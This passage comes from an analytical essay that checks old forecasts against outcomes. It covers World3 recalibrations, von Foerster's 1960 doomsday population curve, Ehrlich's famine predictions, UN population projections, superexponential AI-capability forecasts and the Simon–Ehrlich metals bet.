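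That is an improvement of 18 percent, which is modest given that the search could adjust 35 numbers. Industrial output and pollution fitted much better afterwards, but food and resources fitted slightly worse, and the error for human welfare doubled. The NRMSD for food was about 1.1. Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth rates for food, so the typical error was larger than the average growth rate.

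The retuned model still collapses, between 2024 and 2030, because resources run short. The team repeated the search with other weights and other starting values for the resource stock. The resulting settings differed, but all of them produced a collapse.

Some of the new settings are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75 to 102 percent. The delay before pollution causes harm grows from 20 years to 116, which moves the pollution peak about 50 years later. The team suggests this shift may come from using carbon dioxide as a proxy for all pollution.

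The largest change they report is in the average lifetime of industrial capital, from 2 years to about 15. The 2-year starting figure looks like a mistake. Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Ind_Cap*, a documentation page for the model, and WhyNot, a separate software version, both give the original value as 14 years. Two years is the model's lifetime for agricultural inputs. Industry could not have kept running with that lifetime, because half of its capital would wear out each year while each unit of capital produced only about a third of a unit of output. The recalibrated value seems to be close to the one the 1972 modellers used, so critics should not cite the reported change as proof that the model needed drastic repair.

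The 102 percent labour force is a better reason for doubt. It suggests that the program was adjusting parameters to compensate for errors in the data, the model's equations or elsewhere. In *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026) retuned all five sectors at once with a faster method. They report that this exposed weaknesses in some of World3's assumptions and in some of the data series used as proxies for its variables.

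### How loose the data are

The pollution comparison shows how much a result can depend on the choice of data. World3's pollution variable covers every long-lived pollutant, a total nobody measures. Turner instead used the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, minus 300 parts per million because the model assumes no pollution in 1900. Measured this way, pollution grew by a factor of 2.7 between 1970 and 2000, while the full concentration rose by only about 13 percent.

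Herrington used both carbon dioxide and discarded plastic as measures of pollution. Pollution in the standard run was 64 percent too high when compared with carbon dioxide and 20 percent too low when compared with plastic. Her scoring rule required only one of the two to fit, so pollution counted as a match.

Resources are also hard to compare with the scenarios. Turner deliberately made assumptions that favored the model's critics. He assumed that metals would never run short, counted only energy, and put the original stock at between 60,000 and 150,000 exajoules. That range is so wide that three scenarios with quite different futures can all look compatible with the data.

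The ranking of the scenarios also depends on the method. Nebel's team found that the standard run fitted slightly better than the doubled-resources scenario. Herrington found the reverse, although both studies used the later version of the model and similar data.

### What a match during growth can show

World3 did well on the growth phase. The 1972 standard run had population, food and industry all growing for another three decades, and its values for all three in 2000 were within about 5 percent of the data. Herrington wrote in *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), an essay republished by the book's sponsor, the Club of Rome, that she could name no other model that had forecast so accurately several decades ahead. But some of the accuracy she found came from later retuning, since the 1972 version fitted her data less well.

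Sceptics reply that any model of steady growth would have fitted, which is partly true for population. Around 1970 there were about 3.7 billion people, and their number was growing by roughly 2 percent a year. Extending that rate to 2000 gives 6.7 billion, about 9 percent above the real figure of 6.1 billion and close enough to pass Turner's test on value. But it also gives an increase of some 130 million a year in 2000, when the real increase was about 80 million, so it fails his test on rate of change. The standard run passes both tests. The slowdown counts somewhat in World3's favour, even though the model's birth and death rates were wrong.

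The fit to Turner's data does not test the collapse in the standard run. Industry declines in that run because mining takes a growing share of capital, and this share does not start to rise until nearly half of the resource stock is gone. Turner estimated that 76 to 91 percent of the real stock was left in 2000, and the model's stock was also still well above half that year. A modeller could replace the steep rise in mining's share with a gentle one, or remove it altogether, and the model would fit Turner's data equally well.

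Thirty years of data at low pollution also can't show whether World3 is right about the effects of high pollution, which causes the collapse when resources are doubled. In the model, pollution at two or three times the 1970 level shortens lives by only about 0.2 percent, and it takes 40 times the 1970 level to cut life expectancy by 10 percent.

A model's match with data from a period of growth is evidence only about the parts of the model that were active in that period. If two models make the same predictions up to 2020, and only one predicts a collapse after that, a perfect fit up to 2020 doesn't favour either model.

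Turner replies that the sectors of World3 are so closely linked that a serious flaw in one would spread to the others and spoil the fit in several places. This is a good argument about links that were already having an effect, but it does not cover a link that had not yet affected anything. Even active flaws can stay hidden, as the birth and death errors did by cancelling each other out.

Nebel and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the model's connections and their retuning are "only valid for the rising edge" of the curves, because a collapsing society would reorganize itself in ways World3 does not represent. This is a reason to distrust the shape of the projected decline. It also weakens their date for the peak, which depends on resource data they describe as among their least accurate.

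### Has industrial output turned down?

In the retuned model, industrial output peaks at about the time the study appeared, so this forecast can already be checked. Nebel's team saw slower growth in world industrial production but no turning point. They also noted falls in the Human Development Index from 2019 and in its education component from 2021, but those years include the Covid-19 pandemic, and World3 is not meant to reproduce short shocks.

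Ugo Bardi, the chemist who defended the model against Nordhaus, took the new result seriously. In *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, Bardi (2025) warned of a cliff "right in front of us". Berndt Warm reran Nebel's model and described the results in a January 2026 guest post on Bardi's blog, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026). He reports that the model shows industrial output slumping in 2025 or earlier, and that "this slump did not occur". Warm's admission is more credible because he is sympathetic to the model and expects a decline soon.

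His evidence is world motor vehicle production, which peaked in 2017 and climbed back to another high in 2025. Vehicle production is a narrow measure of industrial output, and Warm thinks electric car subsidies raised the latest figure a little. German industrial production has been falling slowly since 2017 or 2018, but factories can close in one country while others open elsewhere. World3 models industrial output for the whole world, and neither series shows that total in steep decline.

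Warm blames pandemic-era data for the error. He raised the initial resource stock by about a fifth to best match vehicle production, which moved the peak to about now. This correction is reasonable if the old estimate was too low. But the new peak is not independent evidence, because he fitted the stock to a series that had stopped growing.

By his account, industrial output under standard-run assumptions peaked in 2010 in the 1972 book, about 2018 in the technical report that followed, about 2020 in the version Herrington used and 2023 in Nebel's. *The Limits to Growth* explicitly did not promise dates, so a shift of 13 years over half a century is not large. But the forecast of a peak has not yet passed a test, because revisions have postponed the peak each time it came due.

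### What would decide by 2030 or 2040

The scenarios now differ enough that data from the next fifteen years can help distinguish between them. The table shows the approximate course of three scenarios in the 2004 version.

| Scenario | What happens | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Industry declines during the 2020s as extraction absorbs capital. Population peaks around 2030 because deaths rise. | Industrial output per person and life expectancy still rising in 2030 |
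| Doubled resources | Industry grows for about 20 years longer. Then pollution cuts harvests and shortens lives. | Industrial output, food per person and life expectancy all still rising in 2040 |
| Comprehensive technology | Living standards decline moderately from around 2030 because clean technology costs so much. | Living standards still rising in 2040 |

The stabilized world scenario is missing because it assumes that the world adopted its policies in 2002. That did not happen, so the scenario cannot be tested against later data.

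If industrial output falls while the share of investment going into extracting fuels and minerals rises, the standard run will have correctly predicted both the decline and its cause. A fall in output while that share stays flat would not confirm the standard run, because it would have another cause, such as a war, a pandemic or a financial crisis. When Turner applied World3's rule for the share to his low estimate of energy resources, the share began to rise noticeably around 2030.

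Turner extended the trends of his day and found that births might fall to the level of deaths around 2030, give or take a decade. World population could therefore peak at roughly the time it does in the standard run because families are smaller, even if nobody goes hungry. Deaths per thousand people can rise simply because a population is ageing, so life expectancy is a better guide to whether hunger or smaller families caused the peak.

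Growth through 2040 would count against all three scenarios in the table, but it would not refute the 1972 book's broader claim that growth must stop by about 2070 unless the system changes. Defenders could also revise the estimated resource stock upward again, which would further postpone the predicted collapse. Those who want a real test could publish their current estimate of the stock and the largest later correction they would accept.

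## Forecasts of runaway population and mass famine

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a curve in *Science* on which the world's population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, so this forecast is easier to judge than World3's moving peak.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's team argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population invents more, protects itself better and therefore grows faster. In ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate is a constant a, so dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people. The team let the growth rate rise with N:

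dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

They fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, found that k was about 0.99, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The .87 is what puts doomsday in mid-November.

An exponentially growing population doubles at fixed intervals and never becomes infinite. On this hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the population becomes infinite. From 1960, the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, then 8, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years.

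| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

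For over thirty years, the curve's population forecasts looked too low. The mathematician Brad Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the actual population was still above the curve. But the actual growth rate had fallen below the curve's in the 1970s. Anyone comparing only population totals would have noticed the slowdown about twenty years late.

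Population fell below the projected curve because fertility dropped from an average of about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two now. Von Foerster's team was right that a growing population would find ways to feed itself, but wrong about fertility, because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer and healthier.

Population could not have followed the curve until 2026 in any case. Even the fastest-growing countries have only about 50 births a year for every thousand people, so a population can't grow by much more than 5 percent a year even if nobody dies. The curve's growth rate passes 5 percent around 2007, which could have been calculated in 1960.

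### How seriously the authors meant it

The paper's subtitle makes the date conditional on population growing as it had over the previous two thousand years. Much of the text is a joke. It proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady and dates the first human to 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. It also says that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death" (quoted in DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

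The jokes had a serious purpose, since the authors wanted governments to take up population control and hold families to just over two children. They also made claims for the curve that don't read as jokes. They gave their date a margin of five and a half years either way. They calculated that Napoleon, with the data of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years, and added that they had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last observation. That figure is right as a measure of time, since 68 years is about 4 percent of two millennia, but in those 68 years the curve goes from under three billion people to infinity.

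Fifteen days after the paper appeared, Science News ran *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), a headline that left out the condition. The following March, *Science* printed *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), an exchange of letters that included von Foerster's team.

DeGeurin calls the estimate "dead wrong", which is a fair judgment of the date. Read as a conditional forecast, the estimate no longer applies, because population stopped following the earlier growth trend. But it deserves little credit for being conditional, since biology rules out the condition. The paper is most useful as an argument that the trend had to end, though it didn't reliably show when or how.

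### What Ehrlich and the Paddocks predicted

Ehrlich made the same kind of argument in *The Population Bomb* (1968). He calculated that if the population kept doubling every 37 years, an assumption he called absurd, the planet would hold roughly 100 people per square yard in about 900 years. He also wrote that Calcutta could have 66 million inhabitants by 2000 if trends continued, "which they cannot". So he understood the difference between a projection and a prediction.

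Ehrlich's famine forecast was a prediction with a date, a number and an explicit denial that action could prevent it. He opened the prologue with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve in the 1970s, whatever crash programs anyone began. He added that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". More food could save many lives, he wrote, but only as a "stay of execution" unless population control came with it. That last claim is conditional and has no date.

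The book's imagined futures are weaker evidence against Ehrlich. They include a fever that kills 120 million people by 1974 and food rationing in the United States by 1984. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* notes that he offered these as "possibilities, not predictions". Critics who list them among his failed predictions are mistaken, and his actual predictions are enough to make their case.

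William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul had published *Famine—1975!* a year earlier. Defant (2026), in *A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism*, quotes their claim that "the calamity will be upon us by 1975". They expected the United States to be the only country with much grain to spare, and proposed that it sort hungry nations as army doctors sort the wounded. *Book Review: Threat of Famine*, a 1968 notice signed S. D. S., lists some of their verdicts: America should abandon India, Egypt and Haiti as hopeless; Libya and Gambia would manage without help; and Tunisia and Pakistan should get the food.

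These fears had some basis. India's monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and the United States was shipping about a fifth of its wheat crop there to prevent a famine. A reader in 1967 could reasonably have thought the emergency was the start of something worse.

### What happened to hunger

Famines in the 1970s killed perhaps a few million people in total. Time reported an estimate of 100,000 deaths in Ethiopia, and the famines in Bangladesh and Cambodia killed more. The forecast of "hundreds of millions" of deaths means at least 200 million, and three million would be 1.5 percent of that.

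Famine deaths are hard to count, because hungry people often die of measles or diarrhoea and nobody records hunger as the cause. Ehrlich's claim about the death rate avoids this problem, because the rate includes deaths from every cause. Two hundred million extra deaths in ten years would be 20 million a year. In a world of about four billion people, that would raise the death rate from about 13 per thousand to about 18. According to an encyclopedia article on his book *The Population Bomb*, the rate instead fell from 13 per thousand in 1965–74 to 10 in the late 1980s.

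The same article reports that food energy per person grew by 24 percent while the population more than doubled, and that the share of people who were undernourished fell from about a third to about 16 percent. Hunger remained a disaster for hundreds of millions of people, but it did not grow as Ehrlich and the Paddocks predicted.

### Separating the causes of the miss

New crop varieties, trade and falling birth rates are the usual explanations for why these forecasts failed. They took effect at different speeds, and only new crop varieties and trade can explain why the 1970s went better than forecast.

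New wheat varieties helped the most in India. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug, working in Mexico, had bred wheat with short, stiff stalks. Traditional wheat grows tall when heavily fertilized and falls over under the weight of its grain. Borlaug's wheat stayed upright, so farmers could use far more fertilizer and harvest far more grain. India bought 18,000 tons of the seed in 1966. Between 1965 and 1970, its wheat harvest rose by roughly 60 percent, from about 12 million tons to about 20 million, while its population grew by about 12 percent.

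According to a review of their book on the PorPor Books Blog, the Paddocks knew of Borlaug's wheat but judged that it would not be enough to save India, the Philippines, Egypt or Haiti. They considered the right factor but greatly underestimated how quickly farmers would adopt it, which is an easier mistake to make than ignoring technology altogether.

Trade helped countries whose own harvests fell short. The world grain trade roughly doubled during the 1970s, and importing countries bought from several exporters, whereas the Paddocks had assumed that Canada, Australia and Argentina would supply no significant amounts of grain. But trade doesn't help people who have no money. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, its famine year, than in the years around it. Floods had put farm labourers out of work, and food prices had risen beyond what they could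 pay. Forecasts that compare only total food with total population can therefore predict famines that imports prevent, or miss famines among people who can't afford food.

Fertility decline mattered mainly after the 1970s. At the 1970 growth rate of about 2.1 percent a year, the world would have had 4.55 billion people in 1980, but it had about 4.44 billion. Slower growth had reduced the population by less than 3 percent, too little to avert a famine on the scale Ehrlich described. By 2026 the same rate would have produced almost 12 billion people, compared with the actual 8.3 billion. So fertility decline is a large part of the reason hunger did not return after the first gains from the new wheat and rice.

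In the Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation*, Ehrlich himself attributed that decline to education, especially for women, and to jobs for women, access to contraception and the rising cost of large families. Most of this was voluntary, though in the book he had demanded population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

The famine forecast in *The Population Bomb* also wasn't self-defeating in any simple way. Borlaug's seed was in Indian fields two years before the book came out, so the book can't have caused that earlier harvest. Earlier fears of famine did help attract funding for the research behind the seed, so alarm in general deserves some credit.

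### Ehrlich's defence and the dispute over his obituary

Ehrlich never withdrew his warning. Defant reports that he said in a 2015 documentary that his language would be "even more apocalyptic" if he wrote the book again. In 2009 he suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968, which would be 5 to 7 million a year. In the book, he had put the 1968 toll at no less than 3.5 million and called that "a mere handful" compared with what was coming. His forecast of hundreds of millions of deaths in one decade implied at least 20 million a year. Even by his own count, that rate was too high by a factor of about three or more, and the total took four decades to reach the hundreds of millions.

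Ehrlich had a better argument when he called increases in food production a "stay of execution". Borlaug made a similar point when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, saying that the new crops had won a temporary success and could feed people for about three decades if population growth continued. Modern harvests also depend on groundwater that some regions are pumping faster than rain replaces it. The forecast for the 1970s was still wrong, but these limits make its failure weak evidence about whether the Earth can feed ten billion people indefinitely.

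Ehrlich died in March 2026, and the argument over his record started again. On 18 November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called him a "visionary". In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2026) objects that the tribute gave his most influential book one paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She thinks a scientific journal should address a scientist's wrong predictions. She also faults the tribute for leaving out his recommendations, which included pressing India to sterilize men with several children and sending American helicopters and surgical instruments to help. In 1976 and 1977 India sterilized more than 8 million people, and officials sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation.

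The tribute's emphasis is partly justified, since Ehrlich's standing among biologists rests on his work on butterflies and on how species evolve together. The quotation marks are harder to defend, given how specific the prologue was. Demsas's charge about India needs qualifying, because the Indian government had run a family planning program since 1952, and the worst abuses came during a state of emergency, when it had suspended civil liberties and could ignore protest. Dorling's more modest claim in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population "influenced oppressive policies", seems about right.

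*The Population Bomb* closes with a chapter called "What If I'm Wrong?", in which Ehrlich argues that little would be lost if he were, because people would still be better fed and housed. This common defence of dire warnings holds only when the recommended action is harmless, and forced sterilization was not. If America had followed the Paddocks' advice, which Ehrlich praised, it would have cut off food to India just before India's harvests rose sharply.

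### The United Nations' routine projections

While these warnings were selling in the millions, UN demographers were publishing population projections that hardly anyone read. To make such projections, demographers count the people of each age and sex in every country, then move everyone forward a few years at a time, subtracting expected deaths, adding expected births and adjusting for migration. Most of the people who will be alive in twenty years are alive already, so large errors take time to develop. The forecaster also has to state a future fertility rate. The main UN series assumed that fertility would fall in poor countries as it had in rich ones, an assumption that von Foerster's curve had no way to include.

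The UN has a good record of projecting total world population. Its main projections for 2000, published between 1957 and 1998, ranged from about 6.1 to 6.5 billion. The highest came in 1968, the year of Ehrlich's book, and was about 6 percent above the actual figure. Von Foerster's curve was about 13 percent too high for 2000 and too high by a factor of more than three for 2020.

The UN's first forecast, in 1951, put the world's population in 1980 at between 3.0 and 3.6 billion, but it reached 4.4 billion. Antibiotics, vaccines and insecticides had cut death rates in poor countries much faster than the UN's demographers thought likely. The UN's underestimate of growth helps to explain why the next generation of writers was so alarmed.

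Errors are also larger for single countries, and they grow with the horizon. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by the US National Research Council, found that country projections missed by about 5 percent on average after five years and about 17 percent after thirty. Many of the short-range errors came from bad census data, which gave demographers the wrong starting population. Over longer periods, fertility mattered most. It fell sooner and faster than the UN expected in much of Asia and Latin America, and later than expected in parts of Africa. The UN was generally too pessimistic about mortality, but it missed the AIDS epidemic in southern Africa and the fall in life expectancy in the former Soviet Union. Some of these errors cancel in the world total, which makes the method look a little more accurate than it is.

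In recent years the projections have mostly been too high. In 2015 the UN expected 11.2 billion people in 2100, with the number still rising. Its 2024 revision projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline. Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026) reports that women now have about one child fewer on average than in 1990.

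Some economists think UN forecasts still lag behind the fall in fertility. In an August 2026 paper, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a colleague at Northwestern project that world population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that world fertility may have dropped to 2.2 children per woman or lower in 2026, which could already be below replacement, the level at which each generation replaces itself. The UN expects the world to reach that point in the 2040s. In both forecasts, population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement, because so many people are still young.

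The economists' forecast extends a downward trend, and they found no country where that trend had clearly levelled off. Von Foerster's team could have said much the same about the upward trend in 1960. This similarity doesn't justify dismissing the new estimate, which would be off by much less if its trend changed. The two sides disagree about fertility over the next ten years, so birth records will show who is closer long before 2056.

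### Faster-than-exponential curves in AI forecasts

Scott Alexander connected von Foerster's curve to AI several years before he worked on *AI 2027*. His essay *1960* (Alexander, 2019) discusses how the "singularity", the moment of infinite growth, was cancelled. He argues that the old pattern came from a loop in which more people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people, so growth sped up. The loop broke when extra wealth stopped leading to extra people. He suggests AI might restore it, because a company could then add researchers by buying computers, without waiting for people to grow up.

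Some models of AI progress contain the same mathematics. Suppose that an ability doubles in five months and that each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to 5 / 0.1 = 50 months, by which time the ability is infinite. With a constant doubling time it never is. How much this matters depends on how far away the target is:

| Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
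|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 21 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | 50 months |

The AI Futures Project ran into this problem when it forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group's earlier model extrapolated the length of programming task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Nobody knew what task length an automated coder would have to handle, or whether any finite length would be enough. The group acknowledges that people disagree strongly about to what extent the trend is faster than exponential, and that different assumptions about this can lead to vastly different predictions.

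In 2026 it began to give most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI doubles their speed today, that the gain beyond normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a twentyfold speedup. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. With these guesses, the shape of the curve changes the answer by only about three months (first row of the table). The forecast now depends more on the three guesses, which are rough. For example, surveys of programmers probably overstate the current speedup. But people can keep measuring these quantities, and the shape of the curve matters less when the target is closer.

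An infinite value is also less absurd for AI task length than it was for population, since it would mean only that no programming task is too long for the AI. But progress can't be infinitely fast, because chips, electricity and experiments are all finite. The group found that in its model, software improvements took effect without the time needed to train a new AI that uses them. Adding that delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. Von Foerster's team had left out the same kind of limit, a maximum birth rate.

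Population growth, however, began to slow about forty years before the curve reached that maximum, because families wanted fewer children. AI progress could also slow well before any physical limit, for instance if faster coding stopped making research much faster. As with population, the slowdown would show up first in the growth rate, while AI ability was still at or above the forecast.

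## Forecasts of resource exhaustion and the Simon–Ehrlich bet

*The Limits to Growth* lists estimates of how long nineteen minerals and fuels would last. If use kept growing at its rate at the time, known reserves of gold would last 9 years from about 1970, silver 13, tin 15 and oil 20. Those dates passed decades ago, and companies still produce all four resources. The arithmetic was sound, but Meadows and colleagues applied it to reserves, which include only the part of a resource that companies have already found and can extract at a profit.

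### Reserves and resources

A resource is all of a material in the ground, including undiscovered deposits and those too poor to be worth extracting. Reserves are the known deposits that are worth extracting. They shrink as companies extract them and grow when geologists find new deposits, engineers make poor deposits cheaper to work, or prices rise. In Argentina, for example, oil reserves have grown in recent years mainly because companies learned to drill the Vaca Muerta shale, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ survey reveals increase in global oil & gas gas reserves*.

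Companies also have little reason to pay for exploration decades before they need the ore, so known reserves often cover only a few decades of use. This doesn't mean that the ore will run out in that time.

The book's static index is reserves divided by yearly use. It can be too high if use grows, or too low if reserves grow. Governments can also misreport their reserves. BB.LV's *Oil Exists* (2026) cites figures from OPEC, the oil exporters' group, in which the United Arab Emirates' reserves rose by 7 billion barrels in 2025 to 120 billion, while Iraq's fell by 5 billion to 140 billion. Such round numbers suggest the figures are not precise measurements.

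### The 1972 oil figures

To allow for growing use, the book's exponential index applies to reserves the same formula that shows why doubling a resource buys so little time. It comes from setting total use over T years, u(e^(rT) − 1)/r, equal to reserves of su barrels, where u is current yearly use, r is its growth rate and s is the static index:

T = ln(1 + rs) / r.

*The Limits to Growth* put known oil reserves at 455 billion barrels, enough for 31 years at a constant rate of use. If use grew by 3.9 percent a year, they would last ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) / 0.039, or about 20 years. Five times the reserves would last about 50 years. Meadows and colleagues included this last figure to allow for discoveries, and they warned that real availability would depend on "factors much more complicated" than either index. Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* recounts how some later writers nevertheless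 turned the table into a prediction that oil would run out by 1990.

The world did pump about 455 billion barrels between 1970 and 1990, but the match with the book's figures was partly luck. Oil use grew by only 1.4 percent a year from 1970 to 2000, according to the French energy consultant Jancovici, but it started from a higher level than those figures imply. Even so, known oil reserves were larger in 1990 than in 1970, because companies and governments had added to them faster than the world used them.

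OPEC puts the world's proven oil reserves at 1,573 billion barrels at the end of 2025, about three and a half times the 1972 figure, although the world has pumped roughly 1,500 billion barrels since 1970. How long the reserves would last at constant use depends on what counts as oil. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*, which includes liquids that come from natural gas, puts world output in 2025 at 100.6 million barrels a day, enough to use up the reserves in 43 years. SHANA's *61st Edition of OPEC’s Annual Statistical Bulletin (ASB-2026) launched* (2026) gives OPEC's count of crude oil alone as 74.85 million barrels a day, at which rate the reserves would last 58 years.

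The fivefold allowance came to 2,275 billion barrels. Jancovici calculated that what remained of it in 2000 would still have exceeded the world's known reserves, so the allowance looked generous then. By the end of 2025, only about 775 billion barrels would have remained, half of the reserves OPEC now counts. A reserve figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much oil people will eventually extract, although additions to reserves may not keep pace for another fifty years.

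### Five metals and a cheque

Julian Simon expected high prices for a scarce material to make people use less of it, recycle it, look for more and find substitutes. He thought these responses would leave prices lower than before the shortage. In 1980 he challenged Paul Ehrlich to bet on this, and let Ehrlich choose the materials and the date.

Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and a period of ten years. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal. If the basket cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would pay. The bet would be void if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990.

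In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, calculate that the basket's real price fell by 36 percent. The two figures are consistent if the cheque was in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by nearly 60 percent, so the original $1,000 was equivalent to about $1,580, and 36 percent of that is about $570.

The table lists the resource lifetimes from *The Limits to Growth* alongside the price changes from Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025).

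| Metal | Years left from about 1970, with growing use | Real price, 1980 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 95 | Slightly lower |
| Nickel | 53 | Slightly lower |
| Tungsten | 28 | More than 60% lower |
| Copper | 21 | About 20% lower |
| Tin | 15 | More than 60% lower |

Tin had a short reserve life, but its price fell instead of rising as Ehrlich had bet. High prices in the 1970s had encouraged miners to open rich new deposits in Brazil and packaging firms to switch to aluminium and plastic, two of the responses Simon described. A cartel of tin producers kept metal off the market to hold the price up, but it ran out of money in 1985, and the price fell by more than half within six months. The cartel's collapse had little to do with how much tin was in the ground.

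Losing the bet did not change Ehrlich's mind. Meadows (1991), a newspaper column by Donella Meadows of the World3 team, reports that he compared Simon to someone who has fallen from the Empire State Building and is still pleased with his progress at the tenth floor. Ehrlich could reasonably say that ten years was too short, although he had chosen that period himself.

### Replaying the bet

Several researchers have asked who would have won the bet in other decades. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) calculated the bet's outcome for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Pooley and Tupy extended the data to 2019 and measured the metals' prices in hours of work. Our World in Data scored each metal separately, decade by decade.

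*Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) analyses the bet as a financial position. Simon was in effect selling short, so he profited if prices fell and lost if they rose. Ehrlich could lose at most the value of the basket, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) reports that Emmett and Grabowski's simulated repeats of the bet also favour Ehrlich.

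| Analysis | Price measure | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, 99 ten-year periods | Adjusted for inflation | 38% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 84 periods of 25 years | Adjusted for inflation | 41% |
| Emmett and Grabowski, simulation | Simulated prices | 37% |
| Our World in Data, each metal by decade | Adjusted for inflation | About half |
| Pooley and Tupy, 110 ten-year periods | Hours of work | 54% |
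| Pooley and Tupy, 73 periods without war years | Hours of work | 70% |

Changing the price measure accounts for much of the gap. Suppose a metal's real price rises 10 percent in a decade while real hourly pay rises 20 percent. Ehrlich would win on the original terms, but Simon would win by Pooley and Tupy's measure, because an hour's pay would buy 9 percent more metal. Between 1900 and 2019, the dollar price of the basket rose about 30-fold, roughly as much as American consumer prices, while blue-collar hourly pay rose about 236-fold. Higher real pay therefore explains practically all of the 87 percent fall they report in the basket's price in working hours. Their measure is a good one for whether workers can afford metal, but the bet was about whether metal's real price would rise.

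Leaving out war years adds the rest of Simon's advantage. Pooley and Tupy justify this by the clause in the original contract, and wars do disrupt metal markets. However, they also count the War on Terror as a war, which excludes much of the 2000s. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, attributes that decade's price surge to China's rapid industrial growth. Ehrlich was worried about this kind of rising demand, so excluding those years removes some of his best evidence. Pooley and Tupy's percentages imply that Ehrlich won about three quarters of the periods they dropped.

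Kiel and colleagues' finding that Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the periods they studied is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each of their 99 ten-year periods shares nine years with the next, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. If each decade were a fair coin toss, Ehrlich would win six or more out of ten about 38 percent of the time. Their result is therefore consistent with real metal prices rising and falling with no strong trend.

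Their claim that Simon was lucky with his dates is better supported. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the next decade was among the fifteen worst for Ehrlich in their data. Ehrlich's best decade ended in 2008. Simon's win did not depend much on the choice of metals, though. Kirchner found that he would also have won from 1980 to 1990 with a basket of 42 commodities.

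### What a price can show about scarcity

Economists look at resource prices because a low price is some evidence that people with money at stake don't expect a shortage. If owners of copper expected a severe shortage in twenty years, they could profit by holding some back to sell later, which would raise the price now. But people with money at stake can be wrong, and few of them look more than a decade or two ahead.

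Prices also respond to recessions, cartels, wars and speculation. Munroe and Mukherjee (2026), in *Brent crude rises above $100 a barrel as Middle East conflict intensifies*, reported that Brent, the main international oil benchmark, passed $100 a barrel on 9 September 2026 as fighting in the Middle East threatened supplies. It was still around $95 in early December, when Pan (2026), in *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*, described tankers hitting mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Yet the International Energy Agency's *Oil Market Report* (2026), published in June, projects supply of about 110 million barrels a day in 2027 against demand of 105 million. The 2026 price mostly reflects the war, so it is a poor test of a depletion forecast.

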